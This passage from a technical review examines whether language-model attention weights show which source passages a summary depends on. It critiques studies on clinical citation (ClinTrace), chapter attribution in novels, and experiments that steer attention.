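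Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, make these indirect routes longer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* notes that the final response is often a highly distilled version of the thoughts. In a summary from such a model, the immediate source of a word may be a draft that the reader never sees. AT2 can score the thoughts as well as the source, and on a small reasoning model it again beat averaged attention. But its scores for the source cover only direct influence on the summary. Explaining such a summary in terms of the article would require tracing influence from the summary to the thoughts and from there to the article, as CAGE does.

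### Source tracing in clinical summaries

Some researchers still defend averaged attention. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, use it to add citations to medical summaries. Their tool, ClinTrace, averages the weights over all heads and layers and assigns each summary token to the source sentence that receives the most attention in total. Each summary sentence then cites every source sentence to which enough of its tokens were assigned. They tested ClinTrace on 1,603 radiology reports and 1,662 conversations between doctors and patients, with a general model, Qwen3-8B, and a medical one, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for how well the cited sentences matched a reference set.

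| Method | Qwen3, reports | Qwen3, conversations | HuatuoGPT, reports | HuatuoGPT, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 92.2 | 88.5 | 97.2 | 94.1 |
| Citations the model writes itself | 28.5 | 34.1 | 32.6 | 41.9 |
| Similarity, model's own embeddings | 34.9 | 39.8 | 36.3 | 38.5 |
| Similarity, CLIP embeddings | 31.7 | 37.4 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| Random | 27.3 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 30.3 |

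Yan and colleagues built the reference set by asking another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to identify the source sentences that support each part of the summary. The scores therefore measure whether attention finds supporting sentences, not whether the summariser depended on them. Yan and colleagues did not test that dependence by deleting sentences, and they call attention-based attribution "correlational, not causal".

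Even as a test of support, the result is hard to reconcile with SourceSum, the benchmark on which averaged attention came last and similarity of meaning did very well. Part of the reason may be that the similarity methods in the table barely beat random choice, which suggests poor embeddings more than a weakness of similarity. Yan and colleagues used a proper sentence-embedding model elsewhere in the study to detect unsupported sentences, but they report no attribution scores for it, although it was the method most likely to outperform attention.

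For the detection test, they scored each summary sentence by how much attention its tokens gave to the source sentence they attended to most. They expected unsupported sentences to have more scattered attention and therefore lower scores. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported sentence scores lower than a randomly chosen supported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

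| Model | Attention | Sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0.767 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.586 | 0.697 |

The figure for Qwen3 is favourable because Yan and colleagues tried several ways of combining the token scores and reported the best one for each model. Qwen3 scored 0.518 with the mean, the method that worked best for HuatuoGPT. They attribute the difference between the two models to HuatuoGPT's medical training, but HuatuoGPT builds on Qwen2.5-VL, an older design than Qwen3, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

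Withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of HuatuoGPT's sentences raised the share with full support from 61.7% to 72.6%. That removes about 600 of roughly 3,000 sentences, around 490 without full support and 110 with it. About 660 sentences without full support would still reach the clinician, so a tool like this could help someone decide what to check first, but the unflagged sentences would still need checking.

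In the same data, the model sometimes got the content wrong even when attention identified the right source sentences. Among HuatuoGPT's summary sentences whose citations exactly matched the reference, 37% were still unsupported or only partly supported.

The scores are tiny. HuatuoGPT's correctly attributed sentences had a mean score of 0.021, so even the highest-scoring source sentence received only about 2% of the attention on average. Much of the rest presumably went to attention sinks. If so, the score may partly measure how active the heads were at that step, which could also depend on the wording of the summary.

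### Chapters of a novel

The part of the source that a summary sentence describes is harder to find when the source is longer. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine language models summarise 150 novels and used another model to match each summary sentence to the chapters it describes. For one of the nine, Qwen 3.5 9B, they also averaged the attention from each summary sentence to each chapter of four novels. The table shows how often the chapter with the most attention was one the sentence described, for a plain prompt and for one that included Wikipedia's guidelines on plot summaries.

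| Novel | Chapters | Plain prompt | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carmilla* | 17 | 86% | 95% |
| *Kazan* | 27 | 75% | 79% |
| *Kim* | 15 | 41% | 70% |
| *Rookwood* | 51 | 25% | 33% |

Average accuracy is 63%, well above chance, and the correlation between attention and description over all chapters is 0.32. Hicke and colleagues report that accuracy falls with the length of the novel. This pattern is tentative because there are only four novels, and the number of chapters doesn't explain it, since *Kim* has the fewest. Some of the mismatches may be errors by the automatic matching method, which had an F1 of 80 against human annotators.

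These labels again record what a summary sentence describes, which may differ from what the model used to write it. The difference matters a great deal for famous novels, because the models had learned much of the plots in training. When Hicke and colleagues gave the nine models only the title and author of each book, on average more than three quarters of the summary sentences still matched some chapter. With the full text in the prompt, a model might therefore attend to the right chapter of *Carmilla* while writing a sentence it could have produced without that chapter. Deleting the chapter from the prompt would show whether the model needed it.

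### Layers and models without readable weights

The map for Qwen 3.5 9B is also incomplete. Only every fourth layer, eight in all, uses ordinary attention. The others use linear attention, which folds earlier tokens into a running state instead of weighing each one separately. Hicke and colleagues skipped those layers because their computations don't correspond cleanly to positions in the text. A highlight from this model therefore leaves out most of the layers through which source information can travel, and readers can't tell this from the shading.

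Researchers can sometimes reconstruct something like attention for layers that process text through a running state. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) does so for Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model with no attention layers. The first token received the largest share in this model too, and its share grew in deeper layers. Reconstructed maps may therefore also contain sinks.

Even with ordinary attention layers, fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store the full table of weights, so a tool has to recompute the rows it needs from the model's internal vectors. AT2 does this with little overhead, but only someone who can run the model has those vectors.

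Outside users generally can't see the attention weights of closed models. Hicke and colleagues compared summaries by GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the novels, but they examined attention only in an open model. Chlenski and colleagues found that some interfaces also don't provide the log-probabilities needed for an exact deletion test. A user of a closed model can still delete a passage, request a new summary and compare the two texts, though random variation between summaries blurs the result. If a product built on a closed model highlights source passages, the shading probably comes from text matching or from the model's own citations. It could also come from attention in an open substitute model, though Chlenski and colleagues' results suggest that this is a poor guide.

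### Moving the attention

With an open model, an experimenter can raise or lower the weights on chosen words and see whether the output follows. Dangal and Shakya did this with articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. They had found signs that such function words help small models to use earlier context, so they added a bonus $\delta$ to the attention score of every function word, in all heads and layers:

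$$a'_j \propto \exp(\text{score}_j + \delta)$$

At the largest bonus, $\delta = 2$, attention on these words rose by 16–24% at a distance of five tokens, but the models' use of context did not improve correspondingly. GPT-2 and a 1B Llama model showed no significant benefit at any distance. OPT-1.3B gained 1.6 percentage points on average at short distances and lost 0.3 at longer ones. A 3B Llama model got worse, though that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that attention mostly reflects computation that happens elsewhere, and that function words matter because of what their vectors contain.

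This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A bonus of 2 should multiply a favoured word's weight, relative to an unfavoured one, by about 7.4, so a rise of 16–24% is surprisingly small. They also checked the rise only at a distance of five tokens, and they acknowledge that sinks may have absorbed it at the longer distances where they looked for effects. The bonus went to every function word in every head, relevant or not, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of moving attention onto one important sentence.

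In a second argument, Dangal and Shakya compare how well OPT-1.3B and the 1B Llama model picked out a target name from among four invented ones. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials and Llama in 58.5%. Attention fell more steeply with distance in Llama than in OPT, so the model that kept more of its attention also did better, as one would expect if attention mattered. Dangal and Shakya seem to have this backwards, since they present the result as the opposite of what one would predict from attention.

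Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, lowered attention instead, and targeted the change more precisely. They gave ten open models statements of the form "I believe that X" and asked "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but the models often answered no when X was false, apparently because they assessed whether X was true instead of whether the speaker believed it. For false claims, attention to X was higher in all ten models when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. The difference was significant in nine, even after allowing for the length of the claim.

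If that attention caused the errors, reducing it should raise accuracy. Nguyen and Salim subtracted a constant from the attention score between each answer token and each token of the claim. The correlation had held in nine models, but this change clearly raised accuracy on the belief question in only one, Llama 3.1 8B, from 73.9% to 82.4%. When they asked the same model whether X was true, which it needs the claim to answer, accuracy fell only from 80.7% to 79.6%, so the change had not simply made it say yes more often. In Qwen 3.5 9B, accuracy on the belief question rose by less than one point, and the other eight models showed smaller, mixed or no effects.

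Neither experiment involved summaries. Cao and Wang's results with BART give a reason to expect larger effects in summarisation, since restricting attention in the top layers to important source words raised the ROUGE score. A comparable test on a current model would raise or lower the attention on one source sentence, keep the summary fixed, and measure the change in the log-probability of each summary word. It would need to change attention in selected heads, because a bonus applied to every head would mostly affect heads that were attending mainly to the first token.
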